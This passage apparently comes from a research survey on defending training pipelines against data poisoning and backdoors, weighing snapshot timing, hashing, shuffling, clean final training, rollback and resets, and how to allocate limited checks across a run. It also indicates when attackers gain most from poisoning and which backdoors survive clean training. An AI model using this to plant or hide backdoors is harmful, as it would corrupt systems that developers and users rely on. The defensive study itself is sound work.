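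The countermeasures that Carlini and colleagues proposed remove most of this advantage. If the site copies the article at an unpredictable time within a day, the chance that a malicious edit ends up in the snapshot falls to about 0.7%. If the snapshot includes only edits that have survived for an hour, the chance falls to 0.25%. An attacker can make many edits to raise the chance, but that also makes the campaign easier to notice.

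Dataset makers have adopted the defence against split-view poisoning more visibly. After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of several large image datasets published hashes, and a common download tool gained an option to check them. However, the check also rejects images that someone has merely resized or compressed, so the usable dataset shrinks over time. Hashes also don't protect against poison that was already present when the maintainers hashed the images.

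### Changing the training schedule

**Secret shuffling** takes almost no extra work and prevents an attacker from aiming for a particular training step, provided the developer chooses the order after collecting the data. But poison was most effective when shuffled in the Llama experiment, so this defence can help a careless attacker who would otherwise have placed the poison badly. It also makes poison harder to trace, because the training order no longer follows the order in which the data was collected. Shuffling within each month's data and keeping the months in order would make tracing easier, but would let an attacker aim for the end of the run by poisoning the newest data.

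**Training on trusted data last** works well when that data contradicts the poison. In federated learning, clean final rounds repaired most of the damage from flipped labels. The effect on backdoors is less predictable. A long clean stretch erased the effect of the early block of poison in the Llama experiment, but the Surround agent's backdoor faded only slowly, and the command-line backdoor survived every clean stage. The developer needs enough trusted data and a learning rate still high enough for that data to change the model.

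**Delaying the use of new data** gives moderators and other users time to find poison. Wang and Feizi suggest that slowing attacks down could also give detection methods more data, but they didn't test this. How much accuracy a delay loses depends on how quickly the subject changes. In their experiment, a world news classifier was 59.0% accurate when trained on the latest month of data and 25.6% accurate when trained on the latest 12 months. For college news, the extra months raised accuracy from 42.3% to 57.3%. The experiment added old data rather than withholding new data, but its results suggest that a delay would hurt a world news classifier much more than a college news one.

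**Rollback** is the most thorough remedy. Returning to a checkpoint from before the attack and continuing on clean data removes all the effects of the poison. But if the attack began 10% of the way through the run, the developer has to repeat the other 90%. With a reinforcement learning agent, the developer also has to discard the stored transitions that the agent collected under the poisoned policy. If the poison took effect late, as in the command-line agents, the developer may return to a checkpoint that looks clean but already contains the backdoor.

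**Resetting part of the network** takes less compute, because the rest of the model keeps what it has learned. Resets helped the agents in Nikishin and colleagues' work recover from a bad start, but resets would not help against poison that stays in the replay memory. A reset also can't remove a backdoor from layers it leaves unchanged. In the robot models described earlier, replacing the part that produces movements would probably not help, since the most persistent backdoors were in the parts that process images and language.

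### Dividing limited checks over a run

A defender who can check only some training steps should consider both how much damage poison could do at each point and how many steps it would occupy. If poison in one part of the run would do damage $d$ and occupy $m$ steps, and the defender checks a random share $q$ of the steps there, the expected damage is

$$d\,(1-q)^m,$$

assuming that a check always recognises poison and that the defender then removes all of it.

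Suppose a block of seven poisoned steps would produce an attack success rate (ASR) of 90% late in training but only 10% early. An attacker who knows the defender's checking plan will choose the position with the higher expected ASR. The defender should therefore check about 27% of the late steps before checking any early ones, which lowers the expected ASR of a late attack to 10% as well. Further checks should cover both parts equally. If the poison is instead shuffled throughout the run, it touches so many steps that a small random sample of the whole run will almost certainly include some of it.

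The damage depends on the attacker's aim, and so does the best division of effort:

| Aim | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| General damage | Check input quality and, in reinforcement learning, rewards | Check classifiers closely while they are learning their main features | Finish with trusted data, especially against wrong labels |
| Target policy | Check most closely, while the agent explores widely | Check when the agent enters unfamiliar states | Check lightly if exploration has become rare |
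| Backdoor | Check a small random share | Check a small random share | Check most closely while the learning rate is still high |

For general damage to language models, data from the middle of training may deserve less attention than it does in classifiers, because Wang and colleagues found that it had little influence. They did not test poisoned data, so a defender should still check some of this data at random.

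In a pipeline with several stages, a developer can afford to check every fine-tuning example but only a sample of the pretraining data. At the price Gao and colleagues report for examining 500 files, checking all 24,500 examples in Sanderson and colleagues' SFT set would cost about $16, while checking a pretraining corpus of 100 million documents would cost about $66,000. But this price applies when the language model is given a harmful completion that shows which behaviour to look for. When Gao and colleagues tried language models as general detectors, without such a completion, the models did not work.
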